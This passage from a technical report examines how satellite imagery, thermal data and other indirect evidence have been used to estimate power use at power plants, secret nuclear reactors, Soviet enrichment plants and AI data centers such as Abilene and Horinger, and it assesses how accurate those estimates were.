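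The 30-day error is also larger than it would be if each image's error were independent. The training set had roughly a dozen usable images per natural-draft plant per month. Averaging twelve independent errors of 0.20 would leave an error of about 0.06, plus a little for changes in output between images. The actual error of 0.15 suggests that the method's errors tend to repeat at the same plant, which more images from the same satellites would not fix. For example, one plant's towers may produce unusually faint plumes, or the plant may run harder in the evening than in the morning, when all three kinds of satellite pass over.

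Sharper images didn't help much either. PlanetScope's 3-meter pixels gave about the same accuracy as Sentinel-2's 10-meter pixels, though PlanetScope's daily passes provided far more images. That makes sense because a plume can be hundreds of meters long, so the finding would not apply to a chiller fan one meter across.

These tests also leave out some difficult cases. The researchers removed plants that often ran without a visible plume from their scrubbers, and they discarded a couple of hundred images that showed plumes at plants reporting zero output. Some of those reports were probably wrong or badly timed, so discarding the images was reasonable for training. But in a country where nobody can check the reports, such cases would stay in the data.

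### Plants and countries outside the training set

The researchers also tested the method on plants it had not been trained on, including some in India and Türkiye. For 42 natural-draft plants, the on/off score fell to between 0.72 and 0.78. For 104 natural-draft plants, the typical 30-day error rose from 0.15 to 0.20, and the estimates were 0.075 too low on average.

The annual results compare the satellite estimates with a simple alternative, which assumes that every plant runs at its country's average capacity factor for its type of fuel:

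| Plants | Number | Typical error, satellite method | Typical error, national average |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, not in training set | 6 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Europe, not in training set | 27 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| India, not in training set | 50 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Türkiye, not in training set | 8 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Australia, in training set | 7 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The result from India is the most encouraging, because the method did as well there as in Europe despite having no Indian training data. Still, it reduced the error from using the national average by less than a third.

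The method underestimated the capacity factors of Australian plants by 0.12 on average, even though the training set included a few of them. Australian plants tend to run at higher capacity factors than the American and European plants that made up 93% of the training set. The method also underestimated three Turkish plants with scrubbers, by 0.30 to 0.41 in single-image estimates. Those plants ran at about 80% of capacity, while the scrubber plants in the training set averaged 40 to 50%. Hot, dry weather may have contributed to the low estimates in both countries by shrinking the plumes.

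An uncertain model tends to reduce its errors by predicting values close to the average of the plants in its training data. The researchers found that their model tended to predict middling capacity factors and predicted high ones poorly. Any model trained this way would probably underestimate a data center that ran much harder than the sites in its training set, which is the kind of site an observer checking a power limit would most want to catch.

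### The assessment against US data

By late 2023, Climate TRACE had published emissions estimates for thousands of power plants, but most didn't come from satellite images. The plume method covered 1,042 large plants, about 3% of the world's total, which emitted about 32% of all power-plant CO₂. For most other plants, Climate TRACE used national average capacity factors.

Gurney, Aslam and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions*, compared both kinds of estimate with Vulcan-power, their own database of US plants. Vulcan-power relies mainly on hourly emissions data reported to the Environmental Protection Agency and on fuel records from the Energy Information Administration. The researchers matched 1,791 plants for 2019:

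| | Satellite models | National averages |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 65 (3.7%) | 1,726 (96.3%) |
| Average relative difference | −1.1% | −50.0% |
| Standard deviation | 46.4% | 117.7% |
| Within 20% of Vulcan-power | 43.1% | 8.7% |
| Difference in total emissions | −5.8% | −14.0% |
| Average size of the difference, as a share of average emissions | 24% | 62% |

The last row is calculated from the paper's totals, regardless of whether each estimate was too high or too low. The relative difference in the second and third rows is the gap between the two figures divided by their average, so a difference of 50% means one figure is 40% below the other.

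Gurney and colleagues attribute the poor results in the right-hand column mainly to the national averages. Climate TRACE assumed a capacity factor of 0.33 for gas plants, but almost a third of the gas plants in the comparison ran only occasionally and had a capacity factor of about 0.02. It assumed 0.14 for oil plants, but 72% of them had a capacity factor of about 0.02.

The minus sign on the 50% is puzzling. Assuming 0.33 for a plant that runs at 0.02 makes the estimate far too high, but the paper describes Climate TRACE's estimates as too low on average. The paper's average differences in tonnes also have the opposite sign from its total differences. The authors may have subtracted the databases in the opposite order for some of the averages, which wouldn't change the size of the disagreement or the share of plants within 20%.

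The satellite group did much better. Its average error was only −1.1% because overestimates and underestimates canceled out, but the errors for individual plants were often much larger. Their standard deviation was 46.4%, which corresponds to an error factor of about 1.6. If the errors followed a bell curve with that spread, only a third of the plants would be within 20%. The actual share was 43%, so a few plants with very large errors probably account for much of the spread.

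Even these results may overstate the satellite method's accuracy. The plume study tested its annual estimates on 84 US plants, 78 of which were in the training set, so most of the 65 plants in the assessment must have been too. Climate TRACE averages four versions of each image model to produce its published figures. For any plant in the training set, three of those versions were trained or tuned on that plant's own reported output. The results from India are a better guide to how the method performs where no hourly data exist.

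Vulcan-power isn't a perfect reference either. Its 2019 emissions have a 95% confidence range of about −20% to +10%, and Gurney discloses that he owns part of a company that distributes Vulcan data. Neither the uncertainty nor the ownership could explain most of the differences in the national-average group, where more than nine in ten plants were outside the 20% range.

Climate TRACE describes its whole database and methods in the 2026 revision of *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues, 2025). The main text doesn't mention the assessment or address its criticism of national averages. It gives an average error of 1.25 million tonnes of CO₂ a year across 7,163 power plants, whose estimates range from 0 to 35 million tonnes.

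That error of 1.25 million tonnes is hard to interpret without knowing the size of each plant. A 500 MW coal plant running at half its capacity emits around 2.2 million tonnes a year, so the error would be more than half its emissions. For a gas plant that runs a few days a year, the same error would be many times its actual emissions. Lancellotti and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy varies between sectors and regions, and they provide uncertainty figures for each estimate on request. They also report that peer-reviewed methods cover 99.4% of the power sector's emissions, but a peer-reviewed method can still be inaccurate for a particular plant.

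### What carries over to data centers

The plume models work poorly for data centers, which don't use scrubbers or giant natural-draft towers and in many cases have no wet cooling. At sites with mechanical-draft towers, a visible plume, such as the vapor seen at Huawei's Horinger site in China, is good evidence that something is running. A missing plume is much weaker evidence that the site is idle, particularly in summer. The plumes are also smaller, because a 100 MW data center releases less than a tenth as much heat as the cooling system of the 1,000 MW coal plant in the earlier example and usually spreads that heat across many separate fans.

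An analyst could apply the same general approach to a data center by taking many thermal images, estimating from each whether the cooling for each hall is on, and combining the results into a monthly average. The power-station results suggest that detecting whether cooling is on would work best, and that averaging would help less than expected because unusual equipment at a site would bias the model's estimates in the same way every time.

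A satellite method would also have less room to improve on a simple guess for data centers, because their load probably varies less than that of power stations. Guessing the average capacity factor for power stations gives a typical error of 0.27 over 30 days, and the plume models could improve on that. If the load factors of large, fully occupied data centers all lay between 0.5 and 0.8, a constant guess of 0.65 would never be off by more than 0.15. A model with a typical error of 0.15 would then add nothing for those sites, though it could still help with new or half-empty ones, where the guess fails.

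The loads that analysts now assume for data centers resemble Climate TRACE's national averages, but they should cause smaller errors because few data centers sit idle for most of the year, as backup gas plants do. As with power stations, the errors could be large for an individual site even if the national total looked right.

The main obstacle is the lack of data for training and testing. The plume researchers had hourly or more frequent records from several thousand power plants, collected by the Environmental Protection Agency, Europe's grid operators and Australia's electricity market. There is no known comparable public set of metered hourly loads from identified data centers. Annual totals would not be enough, because each training image must be paired with the site's load at the moment it was taken. For the same reason, the plume researchers couldn't train their single-image models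 on India's daily figures.

A useful data set would pair hourly facility power with the location and type of each cooling unit. It would also include sites running well below capacity, since a model trained only on busy data centers couldn't learn to identify a quiet one. The plume study used 139 plants, but ten or twenty data centers would be enough for a first test of whether thermal images give better power estimates than a constant guess. Utilities and owners already have the meter readings. Until some publish them, an off-grid site might serve as a partial substitute if its power plant reported hourly output, as plants with stack monitors did for the TEMPO study.

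## What have intelligence estimates of nuclear reactors shown?

Analysts who study secret nuclear sites lack the large public record of metered output that researchers have for power stations, and some site owners try to hide their activity. The analysts have still spent decades estimating reactor power from cooling towers, warm water and steam. In the 1950s, the CIA also estimated how much electricity was used by Soviet nuclear plants that were closed to outsiders, which is almost the same problem as estimating a data center's power from outside.

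### From heat to plutonium

A nuclear reactor releases energy by splitting atoms, nearly all of it as heat. The rate at which it produces heat is its *thermal power*, measured in megawatts thermal (MWt). Some reactors turn part of the heat into electricity, but a reactor that only makes plutonium for weapons has to get rid of all of it.

The amount of plutonium rises roughly in step with the energy released:

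**Plutonium produced = thermal power × days of operation × plutonium per megawatt-day**

*Commercial Satellite Imagery Suggests Pakistan is Building a Second, Much Larger Plutonium Production Reactor* (Albright and Brannan, 2006) estimates that a 1,000 MWt reactor could make about 200 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium in 220 days at full power. That is about 0.9 grams per megawatt-day. At that rate, a 50 MWt reactor would make about 10 kilograms in the same time, enough for two weapons at the paper's figure of 4 to 5 kilograms each. Overestimating a reactor's power by a factor of two therefore doubles the estimated number of weapons.

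An upper limit on a reactor's thermal power gives an upper limit on its plutonium production, just as a data center's power capacity limits its electricity use. For a more precise estimate, the analyst also needs to know how many days the reactor ran and at what power.

*Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) lists the cooling systems of the world's production reactors. Many of the American and Russian ones took water from a river or lake and returned it hot. Others had natural-draft towers like those at large coal plants. The Khushab reactor in Pakistan and the Dimona reactor in Israel have mechanical-draft towers, the type most like a data center's.

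If a reactor returns warm water to a river, the heat in the discharge is:

**Heat per second = mass of water per second × specific heat of water × temperature rise**

The specific heat of water is about 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree Celsius, so a flow of one cubic meter per second carries about 4.2 MW for every degree of warming. *What is the Size of Khushab II?* (Cochran, 2006) reports that large reactors at the Savannah River Site each needed 11.3 cubic meters of water per second to run at 2,150 MWt. That much heat would warm the water by about 45°C. River water at 30°C would leave at about 75°C, which fits the 70 to 80°C that Cochran gives for the discharge.

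An outside analyst has to run this calculation in reverse and usually has only one of the two numbers. A thermal image can show that water near an outlet is warmer than the river upstream, but not how deep the warm layer is or how fast it is moving. The pumps and pipes are often indoors or underground. If the discharge is 5°C warmer than the river, a flow of half a cubic meter per second carries about 10 MW of heat, and 2 cubic meters per second carries about 42 MW.

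The temperature is also uncertain, because the discharge mixes with the river as soon as it leaves the pipe. Farther downstream, where mixing is complete, the analyst could use the flow of the whole river, which a gauge might provide. But 20 MW of heat would warm a river flowing at 20 cubic meters per second by only 0.24°C. That is less than the smallest difference Landsat 5 and 7 could resolve, which Zhang and von Hippel put at 0.5 to 1°C.

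It is much easier to find out whether a reactor is running at all. Building up a practical concentration of plutonium in the fuel takes at least several weeks, so Zhang and von Hippel considered an image every few days enough to detect an operating reactor.

### Is the Yongbyon reactor running?

North Korea makes plutonium at its Yongbyon nuclear center in what analysts call the 5 MWe reactor. The name refers to the reactor's nominal electrical output of 5 megawatts, and its thermal power is several times higher. The reactor discharges its cooling water into the Kuryong River. The center also has a newer Experimental Light Water Reactor and a laboratory that extracts plutonium from used fuel.

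38 North, a specialist publication on North Korea, examined Landsat thermal images from January 2015 to August 2016 in *Checks and Balances*. From February 2016, the plutonium laboratory was much warmer than its surroundings, and ordinary satellite photographs also suggested that it was processing fuel. It was still warm in August, although the photographs by then suggested that processing had probably ended. 38 North offered three explanations: fuel was still being processed, related work was continuing, or the building was cooling slowly in hot weather. Dark roofs also warmed in the sun every summer, regardless of the activity inside.

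The 5 MWe reactor showed no unusual heat throughout the period. 38 North took this to support photographic evidence that the reactor was off or running at low power. The lack of heat is weaker evidence than it seemed, because later results showed that Landsat often misses heat from this reactor when it is running.

A clearer sign came on January 22, 2017, when an image showed the river mostly frozen, with a strip of open water running downstream from the reactor's outlet. Liu and Bermudez concluded in *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* that the reactor was very likely operating. They wrote that its power "may be considerable," but that they couldn't estimate it without measuring the water's temperature rise or flow (the calculation requires both).

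At Midland, Michigan, ice cover varied almost linearly with a power plant's heat output, but the warm water stayed in a cooling lake. At Yongbyon, the river's current carried the warm water away, so the size of the ice-free strip also depended on the river's speed and depth.

Sharper thermal images from late 2023 showed a change in activity but again gave no figure in megawatts. SatVu's *Use case* (2024) describes four images from HotSat-1. The October 28 image showed little of the heat expected from an operating site, and haze obscured the November 17 image. On November 23, both reactors were warm and warm water was leaving one pumping station. On December 6, warm water was visible at two outlets. 38 North suggested from these images that the new reactor might be undergoing tests or starting to operate. SatVu is describing its own product, but it notes that the International Atomic Energy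 Agency and several other analysts also reported increased activity.

### The Beyond Parallel test

Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, tested how well Landsat can detect the reactors' operation. *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery* covers 29 images from Landsat 8 and 9, about one a month from January 2022 to March 2024. The researchers converted each image to surface temperatures, which they rescaled to compare different seasons. They checked the results against ordinary satellite images, reports from a UN panel and interviews with people who knew about the site.

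The table counts the months that CSIS identifies by name in its discussion of the two reactors.

| Status according to other sources | Strong heat pattern | Weak pattern | No distinguishable pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one reactor operating | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Operation interrupted | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A strong pattern appeared in only half of the 16 months of operation. Weak patterns appeared during both operation and interruptions, so they are of little use for telling whether a reactor is running.

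CSIS emphasizes that there were no false positives, meaning strong patterns while the reactors were off, and considers a strong pattern reasonable grounds for concluding that the reactors are likely operating. That is physically plausible, but three interruptions are a very small sample. Even if idle reactors produced a strong pattern 63% of the time, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in all three interruptions. The reactors also ran for most of the period, so guessing "operating" every time would have been right in 16 of these 19 months.

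The classification also leaves some room for judgment. CSIS gives no numerical threshold for a strong pattern and doesn't say whether the people judging the images already knew what the other sources had reported. It also dates one interruption to April 2023 in one place and April 2022 in another. April 2022 is one of the strong months, so if the interruption happened then, the strong pattern could have been a false positive. The 2022 date is probably a slip, because the 38 North article that CSIS cites for the interruption is from April 2023.

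CSIS thinks Landsat's limited sensitivity is the most likely reason for the missed operation. A reactor running at low power might also give off too little heat to detect, and a building takes hours or days to warm up after a restart. Other things at the site were hot too. In July 2023, a foundry next to the reactor was the warmest building in the area, and in January 2022 the warmest part of the river was probably a shallow stretch where the sun had heated rocks and sand. Even when the heat comes from the reactor, analysts can't tell from the image whether the activity is plutonium production or maintenance.

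One image a month can also misrepresent that month. CSIS counts October 2023 as strong and November as weak, while SatVu found little heat on October 28 and clear heat on November 23. The Landsat images may be from different days, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict.

Results were more ambiguous in the southern part of the center, which contains the plutonium laboratory and a uranium enrichment plant. The enrichment plant resembles a data center more than the reactors do, because it is a building full of electrically driven machines. CSIS reports long periods there when the thermal images gave unclear or contradictory signals.

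In late 2025, Daily NK, a news outlet that covers North Korea, reported that the 5 MWe reactor building no longer looked warm in thermal images, although warm water was still flowing into the river. Bruce Songhak Chung, the remote-sensing specialist who wrote the article, suggested that a recent renovation had added insulation, possibly to hide the reactor's heat from satellites.

A 38 North report of new paint and roof work, cited by Daily NK, independently supports the claim of a renovation. The evidence for insulation is weaker because it comes from one analyst's comparison of two images taken in different seasons. A brighter roof absorbs less sunlight and could look cooler by day without any insulation. CSIS also found no heat pattern over the running reactor in February 2023, more than two years before the renovation, so insulation isn't needed to explain a single cold image. Any insulation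 could keep heat from escaping through the roof, but the reactor's heat would still have to go into the river.

### Khushab: 50 megawatts or 1,000?

The first reactor at Khushab, Pakistan, started operating in 1998 with a thermal power of about 50 MW. In assessing the reactor's size, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that its cooling towers could remove 50 to 100 MW of heat (*Analysis of IKONOS Imagery of the Plutonium Production Reactor at Khushab, Pakistan*, 2000). The institute also analyzed Landsat thermal imagery from July 1999 but couldn't tell from it whether the reactor was running.

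In July 2006, David Albright and Paul Brannan of the same institute announced that Pakistan was building a second reactor, which they thought could run at more than 1,000 MWt. They said it could make enough plutonium for 40 to 50 weapons a year, but cautioned that the estimate was uncertain. US officials disagreed, saying government intelligence showed a reactor about the size of the first, according to AFP's *US Says New Pakistani Nuclear Reactor Not Very Powerful* (2006). Pakistan's ambassador told The Washington Times (2006) that the new reactor would be far less powerful than 1,000 MW but declined to give production figures.

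Albright and Brannan based their estimate on a round metal object about 5 meters across, visible in the unfinished building. They took it to be the reactor vessel, the tank that holds the fuel and the heavy water around it. Albright and Brannan (2006) point out in *Further Discussion of the New, Large Khushab Reactor* that reactors with vessels of about that size at Savannah River started at around 300 MWt and exceeded 2,000 MWt within a decade. Heavy water is expensive, so they expected Pakistan to use the vessel efficiently.

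Outsiders found the calculation hard to reproduce. *Pak Bomb Factory* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) describes a few days of trying and concludes that the images didn't contain enough data.

Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the ring was probably a radiation shield and that a smaller vessel would go inside it. He compared it with other heavy-water reactors:

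| Reactor | Thermal power | Vessel diameter | Diameter of surrounding structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRX, Canada | 42 MWt | 2.7 m | 5.3 m (inside of concrete shield) |
| CIRUS, India | 40 MWt | 2.8 m | 5.4 m (outside of iron shield) |
| Dhruva, India | 100 MWt | 3.7 m | About 6 m (reactor vault) |
| L reactor, Savannah River | 2,150 MWt | 5 m | Not given |

A ring 5 meters across could be the vessel of a 2,000 MWt reactor or the shield of a 40 MWt one, and measuring it more precisely would not have shown which it was.

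The two sides also disagreed about the order of construction. Albright and Brannan said builders normally install the vessel first and the shielding afterward. At Khushab, workers had lifted metal rings into the building by crane and welded them together there. Cochran replied that the vessels he had reviewed were factory-made, and that at least some of the surrounding structure had to be in place before they went in. The ring also looked too thick and dark to be a vessel of thin aluminum or stainless steel. Both sides agreed that the building's size was a poor guide to the reactor's power.

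Cochran proposed waiting for the cooling towers as a better test. The first reactor's towers covered about 58 by 10 meters. Soviet engineering data from the late 1950s suggested that such towers could remove up to 0.093 to 0.116 MW of heat per square meter, or 54 to 67 MW in total. Cochran thought this was consistent with a reactor of about 40 MWt, since the towers would remove less heat in Khushab's hot climate.

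He predicted that 8 to 16 tower cells of about 70 square meters each would be strong evidence for a reactor of 50 to 100 MWt. By the same Soviet figures, a 1,000 MWt reactor would need 120 to 150 such cells, or a completely different cooling system. An analyst could miscount the cells or use a moderately wrong formula and still tell the two sizes of reactor apart.

The institute still considered the question unsettled that October. Oneindia (2006) reported that Albright and Brannan were concerned the reactor might be able to run at higher power later. But an increase in power would have required much more cooling, so it should have been visible from above.

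The cooling towers supported the lower estimate. Patton (2012), in *Combining Satellite Imagery and 3D Drawing Tools for Nonproliferation Analysis*, used their horizontal area to estimate a thermal power of 40 to 90 MWt for each of the three reactors Pakistan had completed by then. There seems to be no public measurement of the reactors' power to check this against, and Patton's method relies on the same relationship between tower area and heat as Cochran's. Even so, the original estimate was more than ten times too high for cooling systems of this size.

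The tower estimates are also upper limits. According to Aleman and Garrett, mechanical-draft towers at suspected weapons sites often appear to release far less heat than they could handle, and may run for long periods with their fans off. A reactor that could run at 90 MWt may therefore have made much less plutonium than that figure implies.

Later images of steam helped analysts judge when the reactors were running:

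| Image date | Steam over the towers | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2009 | Reactor 2 | At least initial operation |
| September 9, 2010 | None at reactor 2 | Inconclusive |
| January 15, 2015 | Reactor 4 | Operating |
| February 2016 | Reactors 1 and 2, less at reactor 3, none at reactor 4 | First three operating, fourth apparently not |

Brannan's *Steam Emitted From Second Khushab Reactor Cooling Towers* (2010) based the first reading on steam that seemed to blur some fan blades. No steam was visible nine months later, which could have meant that the reactor was off or that the weather was wrong for visible steam, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Construction of Third Heavy Water Reactor at Khushab Nuclear Site*. The 2015 reading comes from Defense News' *Fourth Pakistani Reactor Meets Long Term Goal* (2015).

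Missing steam was better evidence in 2016, when the Institute for Science and International Security's *Three Khushab Reactors Operational* (2016) reported steam at three reactors and none at the fourth. All four were in much the same weather, so the steam at the first three showed that steam was visible that day. A data-center campus with several cooling towers could offer the same comparison. The smaller amount of steam at reactor 3 is weaker evidence of lower power, since towers can differ in design and in how many fans are on.

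### Soviet electricity from a magazine photograph

The closest precedent for estimating a data center's electricity use is a CIA study of Soviet plants that enriched uranium by *gaseous diffusion*. Electric compressors in these plants forced uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. According to Zhang and von Hippel, making 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in a year takes an average of about 1.5 MW, and over 90% of the electricity becomes heat that leaves through cooling towers or water. A plant's electricity use was therefore a good measure of its output.

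Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how the CIA estimated this electricity in the Urals. In one of the agency's two methods, economic analysts estimated how much electricity the region generated and subtracted ordinary consumption. Small percentage errors in two large totals can produce a large percentage error in their difference. If a region generated an average of 5,000 MW and ordinary users took 4,000 MW, independent errors of 5% in each figure would make the remaining 1,000 MW uncertain by about 320 MW.

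Charles Reeves, who had worked at the Boston Edison utility, instead traced the power lines to each site. In August 1958, he showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the control room for the Urals power grid. A wall-sized diagram in the room showed power stations, lines and substations, but censors had covered the names and meters.

Reeves worked out the diagram in several steps:

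1. He recognized one hydroelectric station from the way its power lines connected, which he had seen in a Soviet trade journal.
2. He followed known lines from there to identify other stations, then compared their generator counts with what a British delegation had seen in 1957.
3. He used photographs from spy balloons to find the paths of power lines through the forest.
4. He compared published line lengths with the map. A 102-mile line supposedly running to the city of Sverdlovsk turned out to be the right length to reach the secret enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk.
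5. He found another copy of the photograph with less cropped off the top, from which he inferred an additional substation at the enrichment plant.

By his own rough count, Reeves used 103 items from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. He concluded that seven 110-kilovolt lines and three 220-kilovolt lines supplied the plant.

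The lines alone would have given only a rough estimate of capacity. They could carry about 1,240 MVA at an assumed 500 amperes each, but only 740 MVA at 300 amperes. Reeves narrowed the range by calculating how power would flow through the network from generating stations of known size. One large station existed only to supply the enrichment plant and another nuclear site, so its output was especially informative.

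He finished his estimates in April 1959. The functions in the table come from Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*.

| Site | Estimated electricity supply | Function | Result of later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk | 1,000 MW ± 15% | Uranium enrichment | About 10% too high |
| Kyshtym | 150 MW ± 30% | Plutonium production | Hidden by clouds |
| Nizhnyaya Tura | Up to 100 MW | Uranium enrichment until the late 1950s, then warhead assembly | Substation layout correct |

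In July 1959, a U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three sites, which provided a check on the estimate. If the estimate of 1,000 MW was 10% too high, the plant used about 910 MW, well within Reeves's margin of error.

The result is impressive, but the check was another estimate from photographs, not a meter reading. It also covers only one of the three power figures, and Lowenhaupt was describing a success of his own division. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, he recalls expecting U-2 photographs to reveal a plant's electricity and cooling-water use, and being surprised that skilled interpreters needed months to work out what they meant.

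Reeves had also avoided estimating power from the substations because he wasn't sure whether the dots on the diagram were transformers or switches. The U-2 photographs confirmed that the dots nearest the power lines were switches. If he had treated them as transformers, his power estimate could have been badly wrong even with an accurate count.

His estimates for the other two sites were less useful for working out what they were producing. The Nizhnyaya Tura figure gave an upper limit on electricity use, but the CIA didn't know at the time what the site was for. At Kyshtym, the 150 MW of electricity was a poor measure of plutonium production, because a reactor gets its heat from uranium and needs electricity mainly for pumps and other equipment. In their table, Zhang and von Hippel put the peak thermal power of the reactors there at more than 2,000 MW.

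Analysts could later use thermal satellite images as a simpler way to check whether a diffusion plant was operating. Zhang and von Hippel showed that Landsat 5 could detect the warm roofs of large operating plants. The main buildings at the Portsmouth, Ohio, plant each covered 11 to 13 hectares, or roughly eight to nine of Landsat 5's thermal pixels. The small reactor building at Yongbyon is much harder to detect. A large data hall might also fill several pixels, but its roof could stay cool if liquid carries most of the heat to equipment outside.

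In *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants*, Zhang and von Hippel conclude that satellites can determine whether a large diffusion plant is running if nobody makes a serious effort to conceal it. But Russia replaced its diffusion plants with centrifuges, which use far less electricity for the same amount of enrichment. An analyst still using the old ratio of electricity to uranium would have greatly underestimated how much the new plants could produce.

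## How close can the combined evidence come to a site's actual electricity use?

Charles Reeves got a good estimate for Verkh Neyvinsk by checking many weak sources against one another. Data-center analysts do much the same with cooling units, substations, generators, permits and company statements. Combining these can give a fairly narrow range for a site's capacity, but it helps much less with actual use, because almost all of the sources are evidence only of how much electricity the site could draw.

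### Six estimates at Abilene

Epoch AI has six sources on the power capacity of the Stargate buildings in Abilene. Some are direct reports of capacity, and others are based on Epoch AI's cooling model and chip counts. The figures range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

The 147 MW figure can't be a simple average of the six estimates, because even five estimates of 139 MW and one of 190 MW would average 147.5 MW. Epoch AI must have given the lower estimates more weight, which makes sense if they came from direct reports and the higher ones from counting fans. The result therefore depends on judging the sources correctly. If the highest estimate were right, 147 MW would be 23% too low.

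As with a hundred copies of one chiller, averaging reduces errors only to the extent that they are independent. If each of six estimates has an independent typical error of 25%, the average will have a typical error of only about 10%. If the errors are partly shared, the formula is:

**Error of the average = error of one estimate × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × correlation)**

Here *n* is the number of estimates, and the correlation is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging six estimates gives a typical error of 19%, and averaging a hundred would reduce it only to 18%.

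Different estimates of a data center's capacity can share errors. The cooling and chip methods both estimate IT power, which an analyst then multiplies by peak PUE to get facility power. Using 1.4 when the true value is 1.2 makes both results 17% too high, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake. Two estimates can also rely on the same document. Crusoe, which developed the Abilene campus, published information on both the campus's power capacity and its number of processors in a 2024 impact report. If the report described a plan that later changed, a direct estimate and a chip-based estimate could both be wrong.

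The models are not fully independent either. Epoch AI tuned its cooling model partly on reference values from chip counts, so later agreement between the two methods is less surprising. Its data on which companies own which chips also draw on its analysis of data centers, though Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of those data to avoid circular reasoning. The Federation of American Scientists study, though done outside Epoch AI, is only partly independent because it builds on Epoch AI's database project.

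Engineers normally size a site's transformers, chillers and backup generators for the same planned load, even though the equipment is physically separate. If all three indicate 150 MW, the site was probably built for about 150 MW, but they would indicate the same figure if the owner had filled only half the racks.

### Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei discloses much less about its campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Analysts there have to work out from images which buildings are running, then estimate how much power each one can use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, its database entry for the site, records these steps:

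| Date | Evidence | Conclusion | IT power in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 complete; colored artifacts on some cooling-tower fans | Building 1 operating | 42 MW |
| March 5, 2026 | Apparent vapor over Building 1; no vapor at Building 4, which still has a crane over it | Building 4 not yet at full capacity | 42 MW |
| May 12, 2026 | Building 4 complete; colored artifacts on some fans; cars parked in front | Building 4 operating | 87 MW |
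| August 18, 2026 | Building 5 complete; colored artifacts on some fans | Building 5 operating | 170 MW |
| About September 23, 2026 | Completion filing for Building 2, announced by the local government | Building 2 to start around December 22 | 216 MW (forecast) |

The colored artifacts probably appear because many satellites record red, green and blue light through separate rows of detectors. As the satellite moves, each row passes over the same spot at a slightly different moment, and software then combines the three pictures. A roof or a stationary fan lines up in all three, but a turning blade is in a different place in each, so it leaves patches of red, green or blue.

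Suppose a 5.5-meter fan turns twice a second, and the satellite records the first and last colors 0.05 seconds apart. The blades turn 36° in that time, and their tips move about 1.7 meters, or three to four pixels in a 50-centimeter image. A one-meter chiller fan spans only two pixels, so its colors would mostly blur together. This sign is therefore much more useful for cooling towers than for air-cooled chillers.

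It also shows whether a fan is turning more reliably than how fast it turns. A fan with eight identical blades looks the same after every 45° of rotation, so different speeds can produce the same picture, and a moving fan could look still at some speeds. A still fan doesn't prove that a building is idle, since towers can release some heat with their fans off, especially in a cold climate.

Vapor is stronger evidence than a running fan, because an operator can test a fan in an empty tower but needs warm water to make a plume. The March image allows the same comparison as the 2016 image of Khushab, so the lack of vapor at Building 4 is stronger evidence than it would be without that comparison. Parked cars are weaker evidence, because they could belong to people still installing equipment.

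Epoch AI uses these signs, none of which gives a figure in megawatts, to decide which buildings are operational. It then adds each operational building's whole estimated load to its total.

That estimate assumes that some racks are empty. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a condensed version of Epoch AI's report of November 6, put the campus's IT power capacity for AI at up to 286 MW. This figure covers four buildings, three of which are operating, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The database gives 216 MW for the same four buildings because Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone, the Horinger New Area.

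By the same reasoning, the three operating buildings have a capacity of about 224 MW, and the 170 MW figure assumes that roughly a quarter of their racks are empty. Huawei's buildings may well be fuller or emptier than the zone as a whole. The servers could draw 224 MW if the buildings were full and 112 MW if they were half full, and an ordinary satellite image would look much the same in both cases.

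According to Xataka, Epoch AI compared its estimate of 286 MW, based on the cooling equipment, with the capacity of the substation, 304 MW, and of the backup generators, 230 MW. These capacities are 6% above and 20% below the estimate, which is fairly good agreement for such different equipment. The fit is worse if they cover the whole facility rather than just the servers, because 286 MW of servers would need 343 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.2.

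Epoch AI's general error factor for IT power is 1.4 in 80% of cases, which would give the August estimate a range of 121 to 238 MW. This range includes the case where all the racks are full, but not the case where half are empty.

Unknown start dates add another error when estimating electricity use over a period. Building 5 was unfinished on May 12 and operating on August 18. Over those 98 days, Buildings 1 and 4 could have used about 205 gigawatt-hours (GWh) for their servers at the listed 87 MW. Building 5 could have added between almost nothing and nearly 195 GWh, depending on when it started.

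Some visible sign of activity supports Horinger's start dates, but Epoch AI counted three buildings at another campus in its database as operational because three months had passed since their completion, the time it allows for installing servers. Counting them raised the campus's estimated IT power from 38 to 221 MW within a month. If installation took five months, the estimate would have been 183 MW too high for part of that time.

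### From capacity to electricity use at 403 US sites

The Harvard-led study by Guidi and colleagues estimates the electricity use of 403 large data centers in the contiguous United States between May 2024 and April 2025. It calculates each site's use from its power capacity and an assumed load factor, so the estimates depend on that assumption as well as on capacity.

Baxtel, a data-center information company, supplied the study with the locations of 675 sites and the power capacity of 397. The researchers used aerial and satellite images to check that the buildings looked like data centers, and map outlines to measure their floor area. They didn't estimate capacity from cooling equipment. Brownstein, who wrote Harvard's announcement of the study, says the researchers used satellite imagery to build their list of sites, which overstates the images' role.

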